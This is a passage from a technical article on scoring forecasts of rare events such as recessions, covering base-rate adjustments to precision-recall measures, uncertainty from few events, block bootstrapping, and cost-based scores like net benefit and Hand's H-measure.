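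Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding cases even to match the real base rate. They tested an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, about 50 of which showed an agama, a type of lizard. They estimated the precision-recall curve at a base rate of 1% in two ways, by applying the formula to all the photographs and by keeping the agama photographs and randomly choosing enough others to make a set of 5,000. They drew 30 such sets, and the resulting curves differed considerably because discarding nine tenths of the non-events had removed most of the information about the false positive rate.

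However, the formula can't account for false alarms that are missing from a small test set. Baygin and colleagues drew 100 events and 100 non-events from the same two bell curves as Richardson and colleagues' best forecaster, then repeated each non-event 99 times to get a base rate of 1%. AUROC was 0.866 both times, and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A large sample with fresh non-events would have had an AUPRC of about 0.12, because 9,900 fresh non-events would include some with exceptionally high scores, and the copies add none. Reweighting the original 100 non-events with the formula would give the same overly high 0.354. A test set therefore needs enough non-events to measure the low false positive rates that matter when events are rare.

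The reference base rate can also affect which model ranks highest. Siblini and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models on each of four datasets with base rates below 1%. When they recomputed AUPRC at a reference base rate of 50%, the rankings were closer to AUROC's than to the original AUPRC's, because each false alarm then had less than a hundredth of its original weight. They advise choosing a reference base rate close to the real one unless there is a reason not to. They suggest the historical average for monitoring a model over time, and the lowest likely base rate for a system that has to meet a strict standard.

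Holzmann and Klar recommend drawing the curve for several base rates, including the one expected where people will use the forecasts. This avoids relying on a single guess about how often recessions will occur, but it requires the recall and false positive rate at each threshold. A published F1 alone isn't enough, since A and B in the earlier example have the same F1 at a base rate of 14% but different ones at 10% and 20%.

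### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose changing the axes of the precision-recall curve instead. They replace precision and recall with

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{recall}}$$

A forecaster who always says "yes" has a precision of π, so a precision gain of 0. Both gains depend on the reciprocals of precision and recall, and the reciprocal of F1 is the average of the two. The average of the two gains is therefore F1 on the same transformed scale. This gives the area under the new curve a clearer meaning than AUPRC, because it represents an expected F1 on that scale. In Flach and Kull's experiments, ordinary AUPRC could easily favour models with a lower expected F1. Siblini and colleagues add that straight lines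 between points are valid on the new curve, unlike on the ordinary one.

But Williams showed that recall gain still depends on the base rate, while precision gain, which equals 1 − FPR/recall, does not. For our forecaster, precision gain is 0.875 in every row of the opening table, while recall gain rises from 0.75 at a base rate of 50% to 0.9998 at 0.1%.

This gives a few events near the top of the ranking a very large weight when events are rare. The curve starts where recall equals the base rate π, and half of its width covers recalls between π and 2π/(1+π), or 8.6% to 15.8% for the recession months of 1990–2024. Half of the score would depend on the forecaster's precision at about the fourth and fifth highest-ranked of the 36 recession months. Siblini and colleagues found the area hardly usable for extremely rare events, because precision gain and recall gain are then mostly close to 1.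 They show that a reference base rate can fix the recall axis too, but the evaluator then has to choose that base rate, as with ordinary precision.

### When more than the class mix changes

These corrections assume that the base rate changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. AUROC and balanced accuracy are stable only under the same assumption.

Richardson and colleagues also tested what happens when the added non-events aren't random, by adding copies of the lowest-scoring one to their antibody data. The copies were correctly ranked below every event, which raised AUROC but left AUPRC unchanged. They think this explains why some ecologists have found that AUROC is inflated when a species is rare. A study of where a species lives can make the species rarer in its data by enlarging the map, and much of the added area may be places where the species obviously couldn't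 live.

A long boom could also raise the AUROC of a recession forecast. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on the 36 recession months and 384 other months of 1990–2024. Adding ten boom years in which the model ranks every month below all the recession months would raise its AUROC to 0.89, although it would be no better at distinguishing the recession months from the original 384.

New recessions can also differ from old ones. AUROC is an average over events, so it depends on which kinds of events the sample contains. Suppose a model ranks the 18 recession months of 2007–09 above 95% of non-recession months on average, but ranks the other 18 recession months in the sample above only 75%. Its AUROC is 0.85. If future recessions all resemble the second group, AUROC will fall to 0.75, even if recessions are as frequent as before. Recall at any fixed threshold may fall too, and adjusting for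 the base rate cannot correct that.

Changing the definition of the event has a similar effect. Richardson and colleagues discuss a simulation by Cook and Ramadas that made events rarer by counting only the most extreme outcomes. AUROC rose because these were easier to recognise. An economist who switched from predicting any fall in GDP to only severe falls would change both the base rate and the difficulty of the task.

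Comparing AUROC between two periods is a partial check on the assumption. If only the class mix changed, the two values should differ only by chance. A stable AUROC doesn't prove the assumption, because easier non-events could offset harder recessions.

### Should the best threshold change as events become rarer?

The threshold that maximises F1 or MCC also depends on the base rate. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, considers this a serious fault. In one simulation, the base rate fell from 1% to one in a million while the distributions of scores for events and non-events stayed the same. The best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99, and for MCC from 0.53 to 0.99. Nikolopoulos argues that an institution can't run a coherent warning system on thresholds that drift towards never giving a warning, and proposes a score without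 the base rate:

$$M = \frac{\text{recall}}{\alpha \times \text{FPR} + (1-\alpha)}$$

The institution chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much false alarms matter. The best threshold then stays the same no matter how rare the event becomes.

The proposal amounts to maximising F1 as if a share 1 − α of all cases were events. F1 recomputed at a reference base rate π₀ always ranks thresholds and forecasters in the same order as recall/(1 + FPR × (1−π₀)/π₀). Setting π₀ to 1 − α in this expression gives M, apart from a constant factor. With α = 0.5, the assumed sample is balanced, and with α = 0.1, 90% of its cases are events.

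Whether drift is a fault depends on what happens to the cost of a miss. If that cost is fixed, the threshold on the probability should stay the same, as explained earlier. But as events become rarer, the same score corresponds to a lower probability, so the threshold on the score has to rise. The table compares this rule with M at α = 0.5, using the distributions from Nikolopoulos's simulation:

| Base rate | Best threshold if a miss equals 6 false alarms | Recall | False alarms per event caught | Best threshold for M | Recall | False alarms per event caught |
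|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 66% | 1.1 | 0.38 | 92% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 38% | 1.5 | 0.38 | 92% | 98 |
| 0.0001% | 0.91 | 2% | 2.1 | 0.38 | 92% | 98,000 |

If the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays fixed, the threshold should drift as the base rate changes. At the lowest base rate, the stable threshold gives 98,000 false alarms for each event caught, which makes sense only if a miss is extraordinarily harmful.

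Nikolopoulos accepts that a changing threshold is correct when costs are fixed, but argues that in areas such as systemic financial risk, a miss becomes worse as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. Missing an event that happens half as often would then do about twice as much damage. This may be roughly true of some disasters, but there is no obvious reason why missing a recession should do twice as much damage in a country that has half as many of them. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the institution can put that figure directly into the cost rule.

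The test on real data has a similar problem. Nikolopoulos used a model's default probabilities for 45,000 borrowers, 6.6% of whom defaulted, and then discarded defaulters until the base rate was 0.1%. The probabilities still reflected the 6.6% base rate, so the highest F1-optimal threshold, 0.71, is less extreme for a lender than it seems. If the probabilities were calibrated originally, 71% corresponds to only about 3% after the removal of nearly all the defaulters. A lender who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should use a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, on correctly adjusted probabilities, which is equivalent to 78% on the unadjusted ones. The F1 threshold therefore moved less than this lender's should.

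For the same 20-to-1 cost ratio at the original base rate, Nikolopoulos's method gives a threshold of about 1% instead of 4.8%. Its loss function adds the miss rate and the false positive rate, weighted by their costs, without accounting for how many borrowers are in each group. A threshold of 1% treats a miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms, not 20. The F1 derivation also wrongly leaves missed events out of the denominator, although the best threshold does rise in the simulation as described.

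Nikolopoulos also claims that AUROC approaches 1 as events become rarer and so stops distinguishing between models. This can't happen when the two score distributions are fixed, as they are in the simulation. These distributions give an AUROC of 0.976 for the "moderate" forecaster and 0.99996 for the "strong" one at every base rate, including 50%. The strong forecaster's AUROC is close to 1 because the simulation makes its events almost perfectly distinguishable from non-events, not because they are rare. The moderate forecaster's reported values range from 0.879 to 0.999 and are scattered around 0.976, as expected in samples with few events. Nikolopoulos calculated AUROC only for samples of fewer than a million cases, which excludes the rarest events.

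Relying on AUROC alone can still be misleading for such events. The forecaster in the table above has a high AUROC of 0.976, but at a base rate of one in a million, it can catch most events only by raising tens of thousands of false alarms for each event it catches.

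## How far to trust a score that rests on a few recessions

Scores also vary by chance from sample to sample, even if recessions stay equally common and equally hard to predict. At a base rate of 8.6%, a sample of 420 months contains 36 recession months. A sample of 42,000 months would contain 3,600 and give a much more reliable score.

### The number of events matters more than their share

In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested whether AUROC becomes unreliable because the event rate is low or because the number of events is small. They started with 3.08 million mental health visits, one per patient, and 149 predictors of a suicide attempt. They kept the patients' real characteristics but generated new outcomes from fitted models, so they could set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%.

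For each rate, they drew samples of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits and trained three kinds of model. They estimated the models' scores by cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the sample and testing on the remaining tenth, and compared these estimates with the models' scores on 1.6 million new cases. They ran every setting 2,500 times.

The errors in AUROC and recall depended on the number of events, and the error in the false positive rate depended on the number of non-events, which are plentiful. With about 1,000 events, the bias in AUROC was close to zero at all three event rates. For precision, F1, accuracy and the Brier score, the event rate also mattered, and estimates from samples of the same size tended to be worse at lower rates.

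The results for one model, a random forest that flagged the 10% of patients with the highest risk, make the pattern for recall easy to see:

| Events | Visits | Event rate | Width of the 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5,000 | 0.46% | 0.49 |
| 46 | 10,000 | 0.46% | 0.32 |
| 46 | 5,000 | 0.92% | 0.32 |
| 92 | 10,000 | 0.92% | 0.21 |
| 92 | 5,000 | 1.84% | 0.22 |
| 460 | 100,000 | 0.46% | 0.10 |
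| 460 | 50,000 | 0.92% | 0.09 |

Halving the sample hardly changes the width if the number of events stays the same.

The figure of 1,000 events is not a general rule, because Minus and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and because some of the trouble in small samples came from the models. With 46 events and 149 predictors, ordinary logistic regression had a true AUROC of 0.57, while ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, reached 0.81.

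Recession forecasters also have few events per predictor. In *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, Chung (2023) had between 2.6 and 3.9 recession months per predictor, below the common guideline of at least ten events. For forecasts three months ahead, ordinary logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.52 and ridge regression had 0.93.

At the 1990–2024 rate, collecting 1,000 recession months would take more than 900 years. Those months would still provide less information than 1,000 independent patients, because neighbouring months are not independent of one another.

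### A rough standard error for AUROC

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 article also gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of its chance error. For an AUROC of A from E events and N non-events,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(E-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{E \times N}}, \qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random events both rank above one random non-event, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random event ranks above two random non-events.

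Billakanti and Shin's at-risk model had an AUROC of 0.826 when forecasting twelve months ahead, with 36 recession months and 384 others. The formula gives a standard error of 0.043, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.91. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 36 recession months. Ten times as many would reduce the standard error to 0.015, but the same increase in non-recession months would leave it at 0.043.

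But the formula assumes that the months are independent. A model that gives one month of the 2001 recession a low probability will probably do the same for the next month. In the extreme case, the model scores all the months of a recession alike, and the sample effectively contains only four events. With E = 4, the standard error is 0.13 and the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.08. The score can't exceed 1, so this is a sign that the formula doesn't work well with so few events.

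The true standard error is probably between 0.04 and 0.13, but the upper bound is rough because it weights the four recessions equally, even though half of the 36 months belong to 2007–09. If months in the same recession were perfectly correlated, the sample would be equivalent to about 2.8 equally weighted recessions, and the standard error would be about 0.15.

More frequent data don't help much. Lahiri and Yang's daily data on the yield spread contain 2,104 positive days, and their AUROC of 0.913 would have a standard error of 0.004 if the days were independent. But those days come from eight recessions, and with eight events the formula gives 0.07. Overlapping windows make the problem worse. A forecast of whether a recession will start within twelve months covers almost the same period today as tomorrow, and even in monthly data, neighbouring windows share eleven of their twelve months.

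### What happens when an evaluator ignores clusters

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a standard error for scores computed on clustered cases, such as repeated measurements of the same patient. The method works for any score that is a smooth function of the confusion matrix, including recall, F1 and MCC. It compares each cluster's four confusion-matrix counts with the counts expected from the proportions in the whole sample. If cases in the same cluster tend to be misclassified together, these differences are large, and so is the standard error. The method doesn't require a model of how the cases within a cluster are related.

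Their simulations used 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 cases each, with strong correlation inside the clusters. When any two cases in a cluster were equally correlated, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true recall, false positive rate or MCC only 18–33% of the time. When the correlation faded with distance, as it often does in a time series, they contained the true value 74–89% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 92–96% of the time in both situations.

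The correction can change a conclusion. Hong and colleagues used a multi-class version of F1 to test a model that recognises people's activities from smartphone data. They tested whether its score of 0.774 on data from 25 people was better than a benchmark of 0.755. Treating every measurement as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, but treating each person as a cluster gave 0.020 and 0.18.

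They warn that the method may break down with few clusters, and four recessions are certainly few. Their sample-size formula gives an idea of how many would be enough. Suppose a forecaster really catches 70% of recessions, and we want an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that this is better than a benchmark of 50%. With independent recessions, the number needed is

$$\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.7-0.5)^2} \approx 33$$

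The United States has had 15 recessions since 1929.

### Resampling blocks of months

A bootstrap estimates chance error by drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the score varies between them. Drawing single months would break up the recessions and treat the months as independent. Billakanti and Shin therefore used the stationary bootstrap, which the statisticians Politis and Romano introduced in 1994 and which draws runs of consecutive months:

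1. Put the 420 months in order, each with its outcome and every model's forecast.
2. Pick a month at random and copy it into the new sample.
3. With probability 1 − 1/L, copy the following month next. Otherwise, jump to another random month. After the last month, continue from the first.
4. Repeat step 3 until the new sample has 420 months, then compute the scores.
5. Do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

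The blocks have random lengths. Billakanti and Shin set the average length to the forecast horizon or the cube root of the number of months, whichever is larger, so blocks average twelve months for the twelve-month forecasts and seven months for the shorter horizons.

These are their twelve-month results:

| Model | AUPRC | 95% interval | Resamples in which it beat the at-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
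| At-risk warnings | 0.398 | 0.107 to 0.647 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.351 | 0.115 to 0.561 | 32.9% |
| Principal components | 0.314 | 0.124 to 0.519 | 24.8% |
| All series | 0.170 | 0.069 to 0.336 | 2.6% |

The interval for the at-risk model runs from just above the base rate of 0.086 to a score that would be excellent for a year-ahead forecast. Some of this width arises because the share of recession months varies between resamples, and AUPRC tends to rise with that share. One resample may contain most of the 2007–09 recession twice, while another may miss it.

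The principal-components model beat the at-risk model in 24.8% of resamples. The at-risk model's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better, although 24.8% is not the probability that the principal-components model is better. The evidence on the Brier score is stronger, because the principal-components model was ahead in only 1.3% of resamples.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Blocks average twelve months, so a block that starts in the first month of the 2007–09 recession has only a 23% chance of reaching the recession's end. The resamples therefore often contain pieces of that recession as if they were separate events. They also can't include any kind of recession that didn't occur between 1990 and 2024.

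### Comparing two models on the same resamples

The intervals for the at-risk model and the model with all series overlap between 0.107 and 0.336. Someone who looked only at the intervals might conclude that the two can't be told apart, yet the at-risk model was ahead in over 97% of resamples. The reason is that both models face the same recessions. A resample full of hard recessions lowers both scores, and much of this shared luck cancels out in the difference:

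$$SE_{\text{difference}}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\text{cov}(A,B)$$

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.13 and their chance errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.06. Treating the errors as unrelated would give 0.18. An evaluator should therefore score both models on the same draw of months and record the difference. Hong and colleagues include the covariance between the two models' errors in their formulas, which allows a paired comparison on clustered data without resampling.

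### Counting recessions instead of months

Another way to deal with dependence is to count each recession as one case, as Stekler and Ye did for the yield spread. Their model had a recall of 8/8 at a threshold of 30%, but a forecaster with a 63% chance of catching each recession would also catch eight in a row 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval for recall therefore runs from 63% to 100%. For a forecaster who caught all four recessions since 1990, it runs from 40% to 100%.

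An ordinary bootstrap fails here because every resample of eight successes also contains eight successes, so the interval has zero width. Minus and colleagues warn more generally that the standard bootstrap may perform poorly when a score is close to 0 or 1.

Counting recessions also leaves no true negatives, since there is no clear way to count recessions that didn't happen. Recall, precision and F1 can still be calculated without them, unlike the false positive rate, AUROC, balanced accuracy and MCC. Stekler and Ye therefore plotted recall against the share of false signals instead of drawing an ordinary ROC curve.

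The evaluator must then decide how early a warning may come and when it ends. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, reports that one yield-curve model gave a recession probability of 50% in April 2007 and 0.1% in August 2008. The recession began in January 2008, so the model gets credit for a warning if the evaluator accepts signals up to a year ahead, but looks very poor if the evaluator checks its forecasts during the recession.

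How a rule defines the end of a warning can matter just as much. An earlier rule that Michaillat developed with Emmanuel Saez combines unemployment and job vacancies. Their indicator didn't return to zero between the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. With the same data and threshold, the rule detects both recessions if a warning ends when the indicator falls below the threshold, but misses the second if a warning ends only when the indicator reaches zero.

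### When thousands of rules make no errors

With so few recessions, a search over enough rules will find many that fit the past perfectly. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) measured the fall in GDP from its recent peak in 4,356 ways and combined each with 2,500 thresholds. Of these nearly 11 million rules, 137,457 identified all twelve recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. When each recession counts as one event, these rules all have perfect recall, precision and F1, so no score based on errors can separate them. Many are nearly identical, since they use the same GDP series.

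When Sikand and Zhang used only data up to 2004, their procedure selected a rule that had a perfect record until then but gave four false alarms between 2005 and 2025. With data up to 2014, the five rules they selected caught the 2020 recession and gave no false alarms. They conclude that GDP announcements are a reliable basis for dating recessions, which seems too strong given the result of the first test.

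Michaillat ran a similar search on unemployment and vacancy rates and found that 1,028 of 95,832 indicators give a rule with no errors on the 15 recessions since 1929. He considers ROC curves unsuitable for choosing among these rules and looks at the timing of their warnings instead. Each rule has two thresholds. Crossing the lower one raises the recession probability above zero, and crossing the upper one raises it to 100%. Michaillat measures how soon both warnings come on average, how consistently the first one is timed, and how far apart the thresholds are.

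He then tests which of these qualities helps to pick rules that work on later data. He hides an episode, uses 34 different methods to choose among the rules that were perfect in the earlier years, and scores each choice on the hidden episode. Of the 5,797 rules that were perfect up to 1977, only 34% were still perfect after the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. The method that scored best as of 1978, choosing the rule with the widest gap between its thresholds, ranked 26th out of 34 on those two recessions.

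When Michaillat simulated the whole procedure from 1978 onwards, the first warning came on average 1.2 months after a recession began, and the estimated probability of recession reached 100% after 4.8 months. NBER's announcements took 6.3 months. The procedure also wrongly signalled a recession during the 2023–24 slowdown. These are good results, but they come from six recessions, and Michaillat acknowledges that he knew the whole history before he designed the procedure. The choice among the 34 methods now rests on seven episodes, and the best method is only slightly ahead of the second.

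### Thresholds chosen on the data being scored

Choosing the best threshold after seeing the outcomes has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a forecaster ranks the months at random, and an evaluator then picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. This forecaster would get 0.5 on new data, but the evaluator's balanced accuracy averages about 0.55 with 36 independent events among 420 cases, and about 0.64 with four.

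Chung avoided this by choosing the threshold before the test period. He divided the earlier data into overlapping blocks of 24 years, trained each model on the first part of a block and found the best threshold on the second. He used the average of these thresholds for the next forecast and repeated the procedure every month. The blocks had to be long because shorter ones might have contained no recession.

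The test period, from November 2006 to October 2021, had 20 recession months, so each one changed recall by five percentage points. The ridge model's recall for the current month was 85%. But 18 of the 20 months were in the 2007–09 recession, so a model could reach 90% without detecting any of the 2020 recession, which Chung found unpredictable. The recall figures in his study are therefore almost no evidence of how well the models detect recessions other than the one in 2007–09.

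### Periods without a recession

For a decade without a recession, AUROC, AUPRC, recall, balanced accuracy and MCC are all undefined. The false positive rate and the Brier score can still be calculated, but they show only how often or how strongly the forecaster predicted a recession.

The same thing can happen inside a larger sample. In their smallest samples, Minus and colleagues left out the tenths of the data that contained no events. That makes sense for AUROC, but it can inflate precision, because every "yes" call in a tenth without events is a false alarm. Pooling the calls from all the tenths before computing precision counts those false alarms.

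Michaillat scores a recession by adding up how far the probability falls short of 100% in each month. For the slowdown of 2023–24, which was not a recession, he adds up the monthly probabilities instead. Both totals are in the same unit, so he can average them, but this treats a month at 100% with no recession as exactly as bad as a month at 0% during one.

The no-skill value should also come from the period being scored. Chung compares his AUPRC values with a long-run recession share of about 20%, and judges that ordinary logistic regression was sometimes worse than random, with an AUPRC of 0.17. But only 20 of the 180 months in his test period were in recession, so the no-skill value is 0.11, and 0.17 is slightly better than random.

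### First releases and revised data

Forecasters have to work with the first published figures, which statistical agencies often revise later. Michaillat gives the example of the 2001 recession. The GDP figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year the revised figures showed three consecutive quarters of decline. An evaluator who tests a model on today's figures therefore gives it information that nobody had at the time.

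Chung used 194 monthly data snapshots, each containing only what a forecaster could have seen at the time. Sikand and Zhang used the first release of GDP. Michaillat chose unemployment and vacancies partly because later revisions to them are small. The yield spread has the same advantage, because interest rates are market prices. Billakanti and Shin use many series that do get revised, and accept that the definitive test of their method will be its performance in real time.

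NBER also announces recession dates late. Chung's snapshots keep the economy in its last announced state until NBER announces a change. The 2007–09 recession ended in June 2009, but NBER didn't announce the end until September 2010, so for 15 months the models learned from expansion months labelled as recession. Evaluators should grade forecasts against the final NBER dates, but train the models only on the dates NBER had announced by the time of each forecast.

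## Choosing a score and reporting it

Researchers often choose a score because others in their field use it, as Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) observe in *Selecting a classification performance measure*. They cite a review in which some 97% of published results were error rates, and an error rate is just one minus accuracy. They argue that the score should match the purpose of the forecast. For a rare event, these questions usually lead to a suitable one:

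1. Who will use the forecast, and to decide what? The answer fixes the event and the horizon. A firm that wants a credit line in place before a recession needs to know whether one will start within the next year, not whether next June will be a recession month. Lahiri and Yang likewise concluded from their comparison of recession targets that the user's decision should determine the target.
2. Does the user receive a probability, a ranking or a yes-or-no call? If it is a call, AUROC describes something the user never sees.
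3. Does the user know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm? If so, the evaluator can add up the cost of the errors and doesn't need F1, MCC or balanced accuracy.
4. Will anyone compare the results across periods, countries or horizons with different base rates? If so, the evaluator needs AUROC or balanced accuracy, or has to recompute the other scores at a common base rate.
5. What does the chosen score leave out? A second score should cover it.

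| Situation | Lead score | Companion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, and the user knows the error costs | Expected cost | Recall and precision | It measures the user's actual loss |
| Calls, and the user knows the costs within a range | Net benefit across that range | Confusion matrix at the chosen threshold | It shows whether the uncertainty affects the choice |
| Calls, costs unknown, both classes matter | MCC | Recall and precision | It uses all four counts |
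| Calls, costs unknown, number of true negatives arbitrary | F1 | Its value for always saying "yes" | Extra easy non-events don't change it |
| Calls compared across different base rates | Balanced accuracy | Precision at each base rate | It doesn't depend on the class mix |
| A published probability with many users | Brier or logarithmic skill score | Calibration plot and AUROC | Each user will pick a different threshold |
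| A ranking of which users can check only the top | Average precision | Precision among the cases they can check | Mistakes near the top matter most |
| A ranking with no known cut-off | AUROC | Precision-recall curve | It weights all misordered pairs equally |

Baygin and colleagues give a similar table for a wider range of tasks. They call it a starting point and say that each application still needs its own analysis of costs.

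### Adding up the cost of errors

If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, the total cost of a set of calls, in units of one false alarm, is

$$\text{cost} = FP + k \times FN$$

Dividing by the number of cases gives the expected cost per case. People who can't name a value for k may find it easier to say how many needless warnings they would accept to avoid one missed recession.

The yield spread's five published confusion matrices give these costs:

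| Threshold | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,660 | 2,716 | 6,940 | 21,724 |
| 0.15 | 1,720 | 2,587 | 6,055 | 18,193 |
| 0.50 | 2,407 | 2,834 | 4,542 | 10,520 |
| 0.91 | 3,590 | 3,755 | 4,415 | 6,725 |
| 2.91 | 11,612 | 11,612 | 11,612 | 11,612 |
| Never warn | 2,104 | 4,208 | 12,624 | 42,080 |
| Always warn | 13,714 | 13,714 | 13,714 | 13,714 |

With k = 2, the threshold with the lowest cost of these is 0.15. Its cost is 2,587, which is 39% less than the 4,208 for never warning. With k = 6, the best threshold is 0.91, as in the worked case, and its cost is 65% less than for never warning. Using 0.91 with k = 2 would raise the cost by 45%, and using 0.15 with k = 6 would raise it by 37%.

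The costs in different columns aren't comparable, because k changes how much a miss counts. They also hold only if recessions stay about as common as they were in 1962–2021. If recessions became rarer, the threshold that minimizes cost might be lower.

### When the user knows only a range of costs

A rough estimate of k is often enough to choose a threshold. Among the tabulated thresholds, 0.15 gives the lowest loss if k is between 1.3 and 2.6, 0.50 if it is between 2.6 and 5.5, and 0.91 if it is between 5.5 and 50. A central bank that can say only that a missed recession is 6 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore use 0.91. If its range is 2 to 10, no threshold is best across the whole range, but the loss at 0.50 is never more than 23% above that of the best threshold. At k = 10, the loss at 0.15 would be 88% above that of the best threshold.

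A decision curve is a plot of this comparison. It shows net benefit, a measure that Hand and colleagues attribute to Vickers and Elkin and describe as a variant of the error rate with unequal weights:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{1}{k}\times\frac{FP}{n}$$

Here n is the number of cases. The horizontal axis usually shows 1/(1+k), the probability threshold that corresponds to k. Net benefit equals the base rate minus (cost per case)/k, so at any given k it ranks forecasters in the same order as expected cost.

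Net benefit has units that are easier to interpret. At k = 10, a spread threshold of 0.91 has a net benefit of 0.101, which is equivalent to catching 10.1 positive days in every 100 days with no false alarms. A perfect forecaster would catch 13.3. Never warning has a net benefit of zero at any k, while always warning has 0.046 at k = 10. At k = 6, always warning falls to −0.011, which is worse than never warning.

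If one forecaster's curve is above the others over the whole plausible range of costs, the user doesn't need to know the exact cost. If the curves cross within that range, the user has to narrow the range or accept that neither forecaster is better for everyone. When a forecaster publishes probabilities, the evaluator applies each threshold to them as published, so poor calibration lowers the curve.

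### Hand's objection to AUROC

Many evaluators who want a single number when costs are uncertain use AUROC. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected that AUROC applies different costs to different forecasters. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, so that a miss is as bad as (1−c)/c false alarms. For calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is c. Hand showed that AUROC then amounts to an average of the forecaster's costs over many values of c, distributed like the forecaster's own probabilities.

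Suppose one forecaster gives 2% in most months and a high probability in a few, while another always stays close to 8%. Comparing them by AUROC implicitly evaluates the first mostly as if a miss were as bad as 49 false alarms, and the second mostly as if it were as bad as about 11.5. But how bad a missed recession is depends on the user, not on who made the forecast. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

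Like the disagreements between AUROC and AUPRC, this problem can change a ranking only if the ROC curves cross. The curves often cross, though. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which one method dominated the rest on only one.

Hand proposed the H-measure, which averages over the same distribution of c for every forecaster:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{average cost of the forecaster}}{\text{average cost without skill}}$$

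Both averages use the best threshold for each c. H is 0 for a forecaster with no skill and 1 for a perfect one. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) says the H-measure generalises scoring at one known cost, and counts its linear relation to total cost as an advantage.

Someone still has to choose the distribution. Hand's original default was symmetric, so it treated misses and false alarms alike, which suits rare events badly. Researchers with base rates as low as 0.032% asked for an alternative. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) therefore proposed a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + π and 2 − π, which peaks where c equals the base rate. For the yield spread data, the peak is where a miss is as bad as 6.5 false alarms, the same weighting as in balanced accuracy.

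However, this distribution is very wide. At a base rate of 13.3%, about 81% of its weight is on values of c at which a miss is less bad than at the peak, and about 31% is on values at which a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few users of recession forecasts would choose such weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos prefer that researchers supply their own estimate of c. If g is a researcher's best guess and s, a number of at least 3, expresses confidence in it, the distribution's parameters become (s−2)g + 1 and (s−2)(1−g) + 1. A larger s makes the distribution narrower.

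### Replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that AUROC is coherent if users don't adjust the threshold to their costs. Suppose the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected cost is then proportional to the average share of wrong calls, which is

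$$\frac{1}{2} - \pi(1-\pi)(2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)$$

AUROC is the only term in this formula that differs between forecasters, so the same distribution of costs applies to all of them. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) adds that proponents of ROC analysis consider Hand's assumptions unnatural and object to imposing a guessed cost distribution.

The reply removes the inconsistency but assumes an unusual user. With randomly chosen thresholds, a forecaster says "yes" in half of all cases on average. For the yield spread, about 40% of the calls would be wrong, compared with 13.3% for never warning. Hand mentions a more realistic situation, in which an authority can investigate some share of the cases and every share is equally likely. Average recall is then π/2 + (1−π) × AUROC, or 86% for the yield spread. AUROC is reasonable when nobody knows how many cases users will be able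 to act on, but it is a poor substitute for expected cost when users have some idea of their costs.

*Getting the ROC into Sync* (Yang, Lahiri and Pagan, 2022) showed that ROC measures can be written as weighted averages of correlations between yes-or-no indicators and the event, which also makes it easier to allow for dependence between neighbouring months. The economists Lahiri and Yang object that the weights AUROC gives to different thresholds are hard to justify in terms of anyone's decisions. Their alternative is to average Youden's J over all thresholds between the lowest and highest values of the spread. This average was between 0.19 and 0.21 in all six of their samples, while the highest J ranged from 0.60 to 0.67.

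Averaging J over evenly spaced thresholds gives the average spread on negative days minus the average on positive days, divided by the range of the spread. A single day with an extreme spread would therefore widen the range and lower the score, even if the ranking were just as good.

*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the H-measure as too complex for general use when costs are poorly defined or vary widely. That is a fair practical criticism, although Hand designed the measure specifically to handle uncertain costs. A decision curve is usually easier to explain because readers can find their own costs on the axis.

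### Scoring the probabilities themselves

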